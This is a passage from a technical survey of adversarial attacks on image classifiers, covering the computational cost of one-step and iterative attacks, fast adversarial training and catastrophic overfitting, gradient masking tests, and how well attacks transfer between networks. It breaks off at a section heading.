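For one attack on one machine, running time is almost proportional to the number of steps, but the time per step varies with batch size and software. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, timed single PGD steps on one graphics processor. For a small CIFAR-10 network, a step took 7.3 milliseconds with 32 images in the batch and 12.2 with 128. Four times as many images took only 1.7 times as long, probably because the smaller batch left much of the processor idle. For a larger ImageNet network, the times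 were 92 and 377 milliseconds, so the bigger batch saved no time per image.

Software can affect running time more than the number of steps does. In the *AttackBench* comparison on CIFAR-10, one library's basic iterative method took 692 seconds and another library's PGD took 282, although both made about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes. The two algorithms are nearly identical, so most of the gap probably comes from the code, though some may be noise because the timings come from a shared computing cluster.

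Because restarts can run in parallel but the steps within a run can't, ten runs of 50 steps finish much sooner than one run of 500 with enough hardware.

### The 2016 comparison on ImageNet

The best-known comparison of one-step and iterative attacks comes from Kurakin and colleagues, who attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on an undefended Inception v3 network with a perturbation budget of 16/255. At this budget, their formula gives 20 steps.

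| | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Iterative least-likely-class method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient evaluations per image | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Top-1 error rate | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Evaluations per misclassified image | 1.5 | 26 | 20 |
| Evaluations per error beyond FGSM's | – | 146 | 54 |

The last row divides the 1,900 extra evaluations per 100 images by the 13 or 35 extra errors. These error rates include the images that the network misclassified before the attack, about 22% of the total. If we assume those images stay misclassified and leave them out of the error counts, the number of evaluations per misclassified image rises to about 2.3, 36 and 26.

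FGSM takes by far the least computation to collect misclassified images if it doesn't matter which ones they are. It is much less useful for getting a particular image misclassified or for finding out how many images are vulnerable. Running FGSM again on the images where it failed gives the same result.

The table also shows that changing the attack's goal raised error more than adding steps did. The two iterative methods required the same amount of computation, but aiming at the least likely class produced 22 points more error than moving away from the correct class. Across the four networks in the study, going from FGSM to the basic iterative method added 4 to 13 points.

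The 78% top-1 error from 2016 is best treated as a historical result, because the basic iterative method fooled Inception v3 every time in the 2017 experiments with momentum. It is unclear why the method did worse in 2016, but a few more steps probably would not have fixed it. Its top-5 error was 76%, so on nearly every image where it succeeded, the correct class fell out of the top five. If the attack had been stopping just short on many images, the top-1 and top-5 error rates would probably be further apart.

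A related experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, on all 50,000 validation images, supports the same conclusion. The basic iterative method stopped improving at a budget of about 48/255. The formula gives 52 steps at that budget and 132 at 128/255, so 80 more steps and a far larger budget brought no further gain.

### Trying the cheap attack first

An attacker can run FGSM on every image and use the 20-step attack only where FGSM fails. If FGSM succeeds on a share p of the images, the average cost per image is

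1 + 20 × (1 − p)

With p = 0.65, this comes to an average of 8 gradient evaluations per image, 40% of the number needed to run 20 steps on every image. If the second stage is the least-likely-class method, the final error rate is still about 100%. Finding the failures takes one extra forward pass per image.

The mixed strategy saves computation whenever FGSM succeeds on more than 5% of images. It saves almost none on a model trained to resist one-step attacks. FGSM's failures on such a model can also make it look safer than it is.

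### Stopping early

An iterative attack can also save computation by stopping as soon as the label changes. According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard PGD code in three popular libraries always runs every step. On an undefended ImageNet network, they found that PGD needed a median of three steps at a perturbation budget of 4/255. If the average is also close to three, stopping early takes less than half as much computation as the mixed strategy. The image may be only just past the decision boundary, which is a drawback if the attacker needs a safety margin.

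Stopping an attack once it succeeds saves no computation on images that the network never misclassifies. On a well-defended model, these images account for nearly all the computation. In a test of a ConvNeXt-L network on ImageNet, PGD with a limit of 1,000 steps used 29.1 million gradient evaluations, 99.9% of them on images that the network still classified correctly at the end.

Doldo and colleagues reduce this computation by detecting cycles. In PGD with a fixed step size and no momentum, the current image completely determines the next one. If the attack returns to an earlier image, it will repeat the same sequence, so it can stop without changing the result. Their program stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and compares each new fingerprint with the stored ones.

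In tests on 12 defended models, with each step a quarter of the perturbation budget, cycle detection did not change the measured accuracy. It removed about 90% or more of the steps on eight models, 42–46% on two, and less than 2% on the other two. The table gives four examples.

| Model | Accuracy under PGD | Mean steps when the attack succeeds | Mean steps when it fails | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
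| R18_ddpm, CIFAR-10 | 59.6% | 3.2 | 35 | 96% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 58.2% | 3.6 | 91 | 91% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem, ImageNet | 55.0% | 3.7 | 583 | 42% |
| Improving_edm, CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 8.0 | 983 | 2% |

The first three models have similar accuracy under attack, but PGD takes 35 steps on average to get stuck on one and 583 on another. A model's robustness therefore doesn't indicate how soon the attack can safely stop. Computing the fingerprints also takes time, so on a CIFAR-10 model where cycle detection saved 46% of the steps, it saved only 35% of the running time. On the two models where it saved almost no steps, the attack became slightly slower.

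The saved steps can be used for restarts, but these gained little. When the attack jumped to a new random start after each cycle, up to 500 steps in total, accuracy fell by at most another 0.34 percentage points on the seven CIFAR models tested. On one of them, the restarts took 11 times as many evaluations on the resistant images and fooled the model on 27 more images out of 10,000.

Doldo and colleagues prefer fixed-step PGD to APGD, but some of the results behind that preference look doubtful. On one CIFAR-100 model, accuracy was 45.0% under their PGD attack and 56.5% under APGD. This is hard to reconcile with experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which PGD succeeded where APGD failed on fewer than 0.03% of images. Doldo and colleagues ran existing APGD code without tuning it, so the gap may reflect a problem with their APGD set-up.

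### Success from 10 to 1,000 steps

Liu and colleagues measured how attack success changes with the number of steps on a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with PGD. They used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and between 10 and 1,000 total steps, and compared PGD, APGD and a Carlini-Wagner attack with their own method, sequential difference maximization (SDM).

SDM takes the same signed steps as PGD but changes the loss function during the attack. It first lowers the probability of the correct class, then tries to raise the strongest wrong class above it, partly by lowering the probabilities of lower-ranked classes. This is meant to avoid a failure that more PGD steps can't fix. In one example from the paper, an altered image had a loss of 1.20, but the correct class still led with 30% against 20% for the runner-up. Another version of the same image had a lower loss, 1.06, yet the model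 misclassified it, because a wrong class had reached 57% and the correct one had 35%. PGD favors the first version because it maximizes the loss.

The table shows SDM's results on that network. The last column gives the extra gradient evaluations for each additional error on the 10,000 test images.

| Total steps | Error rate under SDM | Additional errors | Evaluations per additional error |
|---|---|---|---|
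| 10 | 56.87% | 5,687 | 18 |
| 20 | 58.34% | 147 | 680 |
| 50 | 58.65% | 31 | 9,700 |
| 500 | 58.79% | 14 | 321,000 |

The first row includes images that the network got wrong without any attack. After that, the computation needed to cause one more error rises by a factor of 14 and then by a factor of 33.

With 500 steps, PGD reached 56.55%, the Carlini-Wagner attack 56.28% and APGD 57.28%. SDM did better in 10 steps than PGD did in 500, so using a better loss helped more than running 490 extra steps.

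However, the comparison at low step counts favours SDM. APGD levelled off only after about 500 steps in total, but Liu and colleagues had split its steps over five restarts, or ten for totals above 100. At a total of 10, each APGD run got two steps. APGD starts with very long steps and relies on shortening them later, so it can't work as designed in two steps. A single APGD run of 10 or 20 steps would have been a fairer comparison.

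SDM's settings were also chosen using some of the same models that appear in the results. The choice mattered at 10 steps, where the other setting tested gave 55.10%, below PGD's 500-step figure. At 50 steps, the four settings tested differed by less than 0.1 points, so SDM's advantage there doesn't depend on tuning.

Raising the error rate by the last fraction of a percentage point can take much more time. In an ImageNet test on one defended model, 100 steps of SDM produced an error rate of 70.3% in 3.1 hours, while AutoAttack produced 70.5% in 112 hours.

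### Comparisons under an equal cap

To make comparisons fairer, *AttackBench* limits each of 102 attack implementations to a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 steps that each use one forward and one backward pass.

The "optimality" score ranks attacks across all perturbation budgets at once. It compares the accuracy an attack removes over that range with the accuracy removed by the best combination of all the tested attacks. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the smallest harmful change that any tested attack found. For attacks that need a fixed budget, such as FGSM, a search finds the smallest budget that works.

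For max-norm attacks on CIFAR-10, FGSM scored 62.9% in 7.9 seconds, using about 20 gradient evaluations per image for the search. The best attack, a targeted version of APGD, scored about 35 points higher, at 97.6%, but took 626 seconds, about 80 times as long.

Extra computation doesn't guarantee a better score. A max-norm version of the Carlini-Wagner attack ran for 2,314 seconds and scored 62.5%, no better than FGSM. By default, this attack runs thousands of steps for each of several values of its constant, so fitting the benchmark's cap meant shortening it severely. Its low score therefore doesn't show how well it would do with its usual number of steps.

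Restarts can also use up a capped budget too early. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and another library's version scored 26%. The library's version made five random starts by default instead of one, and reached the cap before trying the smaller perturbation budgets.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* describes the benchmark as a leaderboard that researchers can keep adding to. In its successor, *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ask how to divide a fixed number of passes among several attacks. Their procedure starts with no passes assigned and repeatedly gives more to whichever attack would raise the optimality score most per added pass. They chose the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model.

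The table gives the average max-norm scores on the 13 test models, calculated from the individual results.

| Combination | Gradient evaluations per image, at most | Average optimality |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 passes | 2,000 | 99.29% |
| 8,000 passes | 4,000 | 99.47% |
| 12,000 passes | 6,000 | 99.57% |
| AutoAttack | – | 99.23% |

Tripling the computation raised the score by 0.28 points. In the largest max-norm combination, the procedure gave the first APGD run with each loss 350 of the 500 steps allowed and used 8,700 of the 12,000 passes for random restarts. Under some other norms, it gave one of the attacks only 50 or 100 steps, because longer runs rarely found a smaller change. Past a few hundred steps, then, restarting was usually a better use of computation than running longer, although neither gained much.

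The small lead over AutoAttack deserves some caution because Scionis and colleagues chose their combinations to maximise this score and measured it against the best results from their own pool of attacks. AutoAttack works at one perturbation budget at a time, so they ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

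### Why returns diminish

An attack succeeds on the easiest images first, and each image can count as a success only once. On most models, PGD gets the vulnerable images misclassified within about three steps. As the attack continues, a growing proportion of the remaining images either can't be misclassified by any change within the perturbation budget or need a change the attack is unlikely to find.

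The budget also limits how much extra steps can change the image. If each step is a quarter of the budget, a pixel value that keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit after four steps. After that, the image changes only where a slope changes sign.

Hou and colleagues measured this effect in two CIFAR-10 networks by recording how much each layer's activations (the numbers it passes on) changed from one step to the next. In the normally trained network, the change at the last layer fell from 39% to 7% over the first five measurements. In the adversarially trained one, it fell from 6.5% to 0.6%. Neither fell much further, which would fit an attack moving back and forth near the edge of its budget.

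Spiking-PGD saves computation by reusing layer outputs between steps. At each step, it checks every layer and reuses the layer's previous output if its input has changed by less than a set threshold. Reuse would normally cut off the gradient, so the attack substitutes an approximate one. With the same amount of computation, it lowered model accuracy more than PGD and two related attacks on three image sets, and its lead was largest when computation was scarce.

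That lead may be partly an effect of how Hou and colleagues limited the rival attacks. They reduced only the number of steps and kept the other settings from the original papers. With PGD's usual step of 2/255, two steps can change a pixel value by at most 4/255, half of an 8/255 budget. Larger steps would have made the short runs stronger without adding computation. They also measure computation as the share of layer operations carried out, which leaves out the time spent checking and storing activations.

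For adversarial training, the paper claims that the method performs comparably with 30% of the usual computation, but its detailed results are less favourable. Accuracy under attack was 48.8% with ordinary PGD training and 43.7% with the method at 28% of the computation. The method needed about 45% of the computation to reach 48.8%.

Extra steps stop helping at different points on different models because the share of images the attack can get misclassified differs. On an undefended model, nearly every image is misclassified within a few steps, so a limit of 1,000 steps takes little more computation than a limit of 20 if the attack stops at success. On the defended ConvNeXt-L model, the attack failed on three quarters of the correctly classified images. It averaged about 750 gradient evaluations per image with a limit of 1,000 steps, or 69 with cycle detection.

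### Telling whether an attack has converged

The most direct way to check whether an attack has had enough steps is to run it again with many more and count the new errors. When Liu and colleagues increased SDM from 50 to 500 steps, they found only 14 more errors on 10,000 images, so 50 steps were nearly enough for that attack on that model. Going from 10 to 20 steps would have shown 147 new errors, so more steps would clearly have been needed. The loss is a less reliable guide than the error count because it can keep rising without changing any labels, or level off below the highest value it could reach.

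A cycle in fixed-step PGD proves that further steps are useless, but only for that starting point, step size and loss. Even with a limit of 1,000 steps, PGD left the models tested by Doldo and colleagues with higher accuracy than stronger sets of attacks did, by up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 points on CIFAR-100.

An attack that has converged can still miss many vulnerable images, and the best way to find them is to run a different attack. In the study by Liu and colleagues, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack had similar error rates after 500 steps each, but each succeeded on more than 150 images where the other failed. Together they reached an error rate of 58.1%, compared with 57.3% for APGD.

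The second attack only has to run on the images that withstood the first. After PGD, 4,345 of the 10,000 images remained, so running 500 Carlini-Wagner steps on each would take about 2.2 million gradient evaluations and add 157 errors. That is about 14,000 evaluations per additional error, compared with 321,000 for extending SDM from 50 to 500 steps.

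## Models that resist one-step attacks but fail against iterative ones

Adversarial training solves two nested problems. The inner one is the budgeted attack problem, and the outer one adjusts the weights w to lower the loss on the altered images:

minimise over w the average of [max L(x + δ, y; w) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

Every weight update changes the gradients, so the attack has to run again on each new batch of images. Ordinary training takes one gradient evaluation per image. FGSM adds one, and a seven-step attack adds seven.

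These counts predict running time well. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured 25 seconds for one pass over CIFAR-10 with one-step examples and 105 seconds with seven-step examples. A method that reuses the weight update's backward pass for the attack, and so adds no gradient evaluations, took 13 seconds. The one-step and seven-step passes took 1.9 and 8.0 times as long as this method, close to the expected 2 and 8.

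### The 2016 result on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues extended adversarial training from small image datasets to ImageNet. They trained an Inception v3 network on batches in which they had replaced half of the clean images with one-step least-likely-class adversarial examples. They chose a perturbation budget of up to 16/255 at random for each example, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget.

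The network processed 240 million images during training, counting repeats, and about 112 million of them were adversarial. Using one-step examples therefore added about 47% more gradient evaluations. With 20-step examples, the total would have been about ten times that of ordinary training.

The table shows top-1 accuracy at a budget of 16/255. The iterative results come from a slightly earlier stage of training.

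| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step least-likely-class method | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely-class method | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training nearly eliminated the damage from the one-step attack but gave almost no protection against its iterative form. Against the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the rule for choosing the number of steps gives only two or three, yet the iterative least-likely-class method reduced accuracy to 29.1%, compared with 73.5% for the one-step version.

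Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but the models gained no robustness and lost accuracy on clean images. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. A year later, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on iterative examples made with PGD, and it kept about 46% accuracy under attack, so this kind of training can work, at least on smaller images.

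### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, accuracy was 88.7% on adversarial images with a budget of 8/255 and 76.6% on clean images, so the attack had apparently made the images easier to classify.

FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation contains information about that label. In the three-pixel cat-and-dog model, FGSM always darkens the first and third pixels of a cat image and brightens the second, and does the reverse to a dog image. A network that detects these two patterns could classify every attacked image from the perturbation alone. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an example correctly when the attack used the correct label, but wrongly when it did not.

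Label leaking disappeared when the model was trained and tested with the one-step least-likely-class method, which doesn't use the correct label. Accuracy at 8/255 was then 73.4%, below the 77.3% on clean images. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable. The MNIST network from 2014 had leaked labels too, but only 79 out of 10,000, too few to stand out among the errors that FGSM caused.

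Label leaking can't explain the failure against iterative attacks, because the network whose accuracy fell to 1.5% was trained on adversarial examples generated without using the correct label.

### A loss surface that bends near each image

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found the cause by examining the same Inception v3 network. Training on one-step examples can lower the training loss in two ways. The network can become robust to all changes within the budget, or its loss surface can become so curved near each image that the gradient no longer leads to damaging changes. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking, which weakens the one-step attack without removing the adversarial examples.

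Several measurements point to masking:

- On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found. On the adversarially trained one, it reached 7%.
- The average cosine similarity between one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.
- The average gradient was longer after adversarial training, 0.17 compared with 0.10, so the surface had not simply become flat.
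- One-step examples computed on the trained network were also weak against ordinary networks. The network had therefore made the attack produce worse examples, as well as learning to classify them.

A small bend in the loss can defeat FGSM, as a one-pixel example shows. Suppose that brightening the pixel raises the loss by 1 per level, except within half a level of its clean value, where it lowers the loss at the same rate. With a budget of 8 levels, the best attack brightens the pixel by 8 and raises the loss by 7. FGSM follows the slope at the clean value, so it darkens the pixel by 8 and lowers the loss by 7.

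### R+FGSM

Tramèr and colleagues' attack, R+FGSM, takes a small random step before computing the gradient:

x′ = x + α · sign(z)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y))

Here z is random noise, and α is usually half the budget. The attack needs only one gradient evaluation and stays within the same budget as FGSM.

In the one-pixel example, the random step moves the pixel 4 levels up or down, well outside the bend. The gradient there has the right sign, so the second step takes the pixel either to +8 or back to its clean value. Over many such pixels, the loss rises by 3.5 per pixel on average. An ordinary attack with two gradient steps of 4 levels does not raise the loss, because it first follows the misleading slope down to −4 and then returns to the start.

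Tramèr and colleagues found the same order on the trained Inception v3. The table gives top-1 error rates for the least-likely-class versions of the attacks at a budget of 16/256.

| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
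| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The trained Inception v3 misclassifies 22% of clean images. The plain one-step attack seemed to add less than 5 percentage points to that error rate, but including a random step in the attack raised the added error to 43 points with the same number of gradient evaluations.

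The last two attacks differ only in the first half of their movement, which is random in one and follows the gradient in the other. On the trained Inception v3, the random direction worked better, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that its local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. Two gradient steps did better on the trained Inception ResNet v2, so that conclusion doesn't extend to it.

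Training on R+FGSM examples did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way reached over 90% accuracy against R+FGSM but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD. Tramèr and colleagues instead proposed adding examples made on other, fixed networks to the training data, because training can't distort those networks' gradients. This reduced the masking and helped against transferred attacks, but the network stayed about as vulnerable to white-box iterative attacks as before.

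### One-step training with a random start

Wong and colleagues revived one-step training with a different random start. For each image, they started at a uniformly random point within the budget, took one signed step of 1.25 times the budget and clipped the result. They also used training schedules and lower-precision arithmetic that make any form of training faster. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results against 50-step PGD with 10 restarts at a budget of 8/255.

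| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 minutes |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues say the method is as effective as PGD training. It matches the result Mądry and colleagues had published, but PGD training with the same speed-ups was 4.6 points better. On these figures, one-step training produced a somewhat less robust model in less than a fifth of the time.

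The robustness that one-step training did provide was real, at least on MNIST. Wong and colleagues checked two small networks with an exact verification method that covers every change within a budget of 0.1. They proved 96.8% of test images safe after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

The two results of 0.0% come from a sudden failure that they named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD drops to zero, often within one pass over the training images, while accuracy under the training attack rises. They found that running a five-step PGD attack on one batch after each pass is enough to detect the failure, so researchers can stop training and keep an earlier version of the network.

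### Why the collapse happens

Wong and colleagues blamed a lack of variety in the training examples. Starting from the clean image, FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation by training on ten-step PGD examples after pushing every pixel value to one of its two limits. These networks never trained on smaller changes either, yet they kept 50.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training.

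Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. For an image with d values, a random start followed by a step of size α and a clip gives a root-mean-square length of

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With ε = 8 and α = 10 pixel levels, this distance is about 7.1√d, compared with 8√d for FGSM. The linear approximation is more accurate over the shorter distance. In training with early stopping, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4%, close to the random-start method's 45.6%, while full-length FGSM reached 36.4%.

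The random start therefore prevents the problem only at smaller perturbation budgets. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it worked up to a budget of 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. During one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, three things changed abruptly around the 23rd pass over the data:

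- Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%.
- Accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.
- Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

The gradient at the image had become almost useless for predicting the gradient nearby. The same thing happened in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, and setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers couldn't find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

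Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as alignment falls:

λ · (1 − cos(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x + η, y)))

Here η is a random change within the budget, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At a budget of 8/255, the penalty raised accuracy from the random-start method's 45.1% to 47.6% under PGD, and from 42.8% to 44.5% under AutoAttack.

GradAlign takes about three times as long as FGSM training because its penalty requires differentiating through a gradient. Training on two-step PGD examples takes only three gradient evaluations per image, compared with two for FGSM, and it reached 48.4% at 8/255, so GradAlign was not worth the extra training time there. GradAlign was more useful at 16/255, where it kept 28.9%, while two-step training collapsed in some runs and averaged 9.9%. Ten-step training reached 33.2%.

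The collapse is also less predictable than these CIFAR-10 results suggest. On ImageNet at 6/255, plain FGSM training kept 20.6% accuracy, while the random-start version collapsed to 0.1%. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat this experiment with other random seeds.

### Recent results

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained models with over twenty fast methods, using the same network, schedule and data. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, along with those for a newer method from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), which follows the same protocol.

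| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| LIET (2025) | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT (2021) | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| Pan's method (2026) | 50.45% | 63 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

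LIET tries to prevent the collapse by removing label information during training. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images.

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The size of the advantage depends on the PGD baseline. The fast methods in the benchmark also average the network's weights during training, so PGD with weight averaging is the fairer comparison. The best one-step method matches that baseline on CIFAR-10 in a little over half the time. Pan's method is slightly ahead of it on CIFAR-100 (27.2% vs. 26.9%) and Tiny-ImageNet (20.5% vs. 19.8%).

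Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that barely changes the training loss. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69–77% of its value. Nothing in the training objective corrects this drift. The averaged weights change slowly and stayed robust throughout the collapse, so Pan's method resets the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best.

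There is still little evidence for the reset itself. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it and none of four collapsed with it, but only one of the four runs with it triggered a reset. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also needs a method whose average stays robust, and it fails with plain FGSM training.

Methods that work well on the standard image sets can fail on others. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested fast methods on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, at 8/255. Two earlier methods that work on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM and AAER, kept only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while SORA kept 35.5%. They also searched for better settings for the earlier methods but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard sets.

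SORA adjusts the step size of its training attack to the curvature of the loss. It compares the gradient before the step with the gradient after it, which is already computed for the weight update, and keeps a running score v that is close to 1 when the two agree. The maximum step is 0.02/(1 − v), capped at twice the budget, and each pixel value moves by a random amount up to that maximum. The maximum is about 5/255 when v is 0 and about 10/255 when v is 0.5. On CIFAR-10 it stayed at the cap for nearly the whole run, but on PathMNIST it changed constantly.

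Teymourian and colleagues suggest that a collapsed network overfits to particular step lengths. One network trained at 8/255 had high accuracy under FGSM at 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255. This resembles what Kurakin and colleagues saw in 2016 with fixed budgets. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation, that the training perturbation acts like the hidden trigger of a backdoor attack. The collapse would then be related to label leaking, since in both cases the network responds more to the perturbation than to the picture.

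### When one step beats many

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a simple test for gradient masking that compares one-step and iterative attacks. With full access to the model, the iterative attack should do better. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a poor local solution.

The reasoning is that an attacker who can take many steps could always include the one-step result among the candidates. APGD does this when it starts from the clean image, but standard PGD does not. In the one-pixel example, PGD with one-level steps alternates forever between the clean value and one level darker, while R+FGSM succeeds on half of such pixels.

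A badly configured iterative attack can also do worse than a one-step attack. Three steps of 1/255 can change a pixel value by at most 3/255, so FGSM with a budget of 8/255 may do better even on a model with useful gradients. It makes sense to try larger steps, more steps and random starts before attributing the result to the model.

The test can reveal masked gradients but can't rule them out. Kurakin and colleagues' network had badly masked gradients, yet it passes easily because the iterative attack caused far more errors than the one-step attack. A collapsed network passes for the same reason. In these cases the masking mainly affects the one-step attack, so the warning sign is that the iterative attack does better by an unusually large margin.

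An iterative attack with too few steps can miss the problem. During one collapse that Pan tracked, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was fooling the network. Comparing FGSM with three-step PGD would have shown high accuracy under both.

The 2018 paper lists other warning signs. Black-box attacks may beat white-box ones, attacks with an unlimited budget may fall short of 100% success, and random search may find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. The paper says these signs may not cover every case of masking.

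*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) applies the list. The defended network kept 76.3% accuracy against one PGD step and 43.7% against 20, and it fell to 0% with an unlimited budget. For the random search, however, the researchers tried only 100 points per image, while the 2018 paper recommends 100,000 or more, so finding nothing is weak evidence. The one-step comparison may also be too easy to pass, because a single PGD step usually covers only part of the budget.

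Some defences pass every check on the list and are still weaker than they appear. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) examined four defences whose robustness earlier tests had overestimated, and none showed a clear warning sign. Their gradients were usable, but one term of the attack's loss dominated the others and pulled the attack in a poor direction. More steps with the same loss would not correct that, so the attack needs a different loss.

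## Whether one-step examples carry over better to other models

A network trained on one-step examples fails against iterative attacks when the attacker has its weights, but many attackers don't have them. Kurakin and colleagues argued that such a network still has some indirect protection, because iterative examples are less likely than one-step examples to carry over between networks. If so, an attacker without the weights would do better with one-step attacks, which this network resists.

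Such an attacker can run a white-box attack on a different network, the source, and submit the resulting images to the target. This is called a transfer attack. It needs no queries to the target, and it works because separately trained networks often have similar boundaries between classes.

The transfer rate is the share of examples fooling the source model that also fool the target model. To measure it, Kurakin and colleagues used the source to make adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images. They kept the images that the source classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, then counted how many of the attacked versions the target misclassified. The count includes any images that the target would have misclassified without an attack.

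### The 2016 argument

The case for one-step attacks has four steps:

1. Iterative attacks fit the particular parameters of the source network.
2. Other networks have different parameters, even if they share the source's architecture.
3. Iterative examples therefore transfer less often than one-step examples.
4. One-step attacks are therefore the best choice for black-box use.

Kurakin and colleagues measured only the transfer rate, which was lower for iterative examples than for one-step examples. They suggested that iterative examples may overfit to the source model, but did not study this further. Because the transfer rate counts only examples that fool the source model, iterative attacks could still fool the target model more often if they succeed on many more images at the source.

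### Transfer rates and error rates

The table shows results for two Inception v3 networks that started training from different random weights. The perturbation budget is 16/255.

| | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Iterative least-likely-class method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the source | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Transfer rate | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Error rate on the target | 52% | 51% | 32% |
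| Top-5 error rate on the target | 28% | 17% | 12% |

FGSM's transfer rate is 10 points higher than the basic iterative method's, but the target network's error rate is only one point higher under FGSM. Assuming the source network still misclassifies the images it got wrong before the attack, FGSM causes new source errors on 43 of every 100 images and the basic iterative method on 56. Multiplying these counts by the transfer rates gives about 24 images per 100 that fool both networks for FGSM and 26 for the iterative method. The target's other errors are on images that the source got wrong before the attack or still got right after it.

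The better measure depends on the attacker. A spammer with thousands of interchangeable images can discard those that fail on the source model, so the transfer rate matters and FGSM is the better choice. Someone who needs one particular photograph misclassified can't discard it, and for them the two attacks are about equally good.

This pair of networks is the most favourable to the iterative method. Across all twelve pairings of the study's four networks, FGSM leads by an average of 15 points in transfer rate and just under 5 points in error rate (50.8% against 46.2%). FGSM has the higher error rate in every pairing, by 1 to 10 points, so the 2016 results support a modest advantage for it.

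The top-5 figures support a larger advantage for FGSM. The target model's top-5 error on clean images is about 6%, and FGSM raises it by roughly 22 points, compared with 11 for the basic iterative method. The iterative method usually pushed the correct class out of the top five on the source model, but on the target model it often only pushed that class out of first place.

The least-likely-class method transfers far worse than the other two, but the number of steps can't explain this. It takes as many steps as the basic iterative method and differs only in aiming at one class, yet the error rate it causes on the target model is 19 points lower. The transfer tables don't include the one-step version of the same attack, which would have been the natural comparison.

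Raising the perturbation limit also helps transfer more than it helps white-box attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the limit from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of examples that fooled the source model rose by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target model rose by more than 20%.

### Step size and the length of the change

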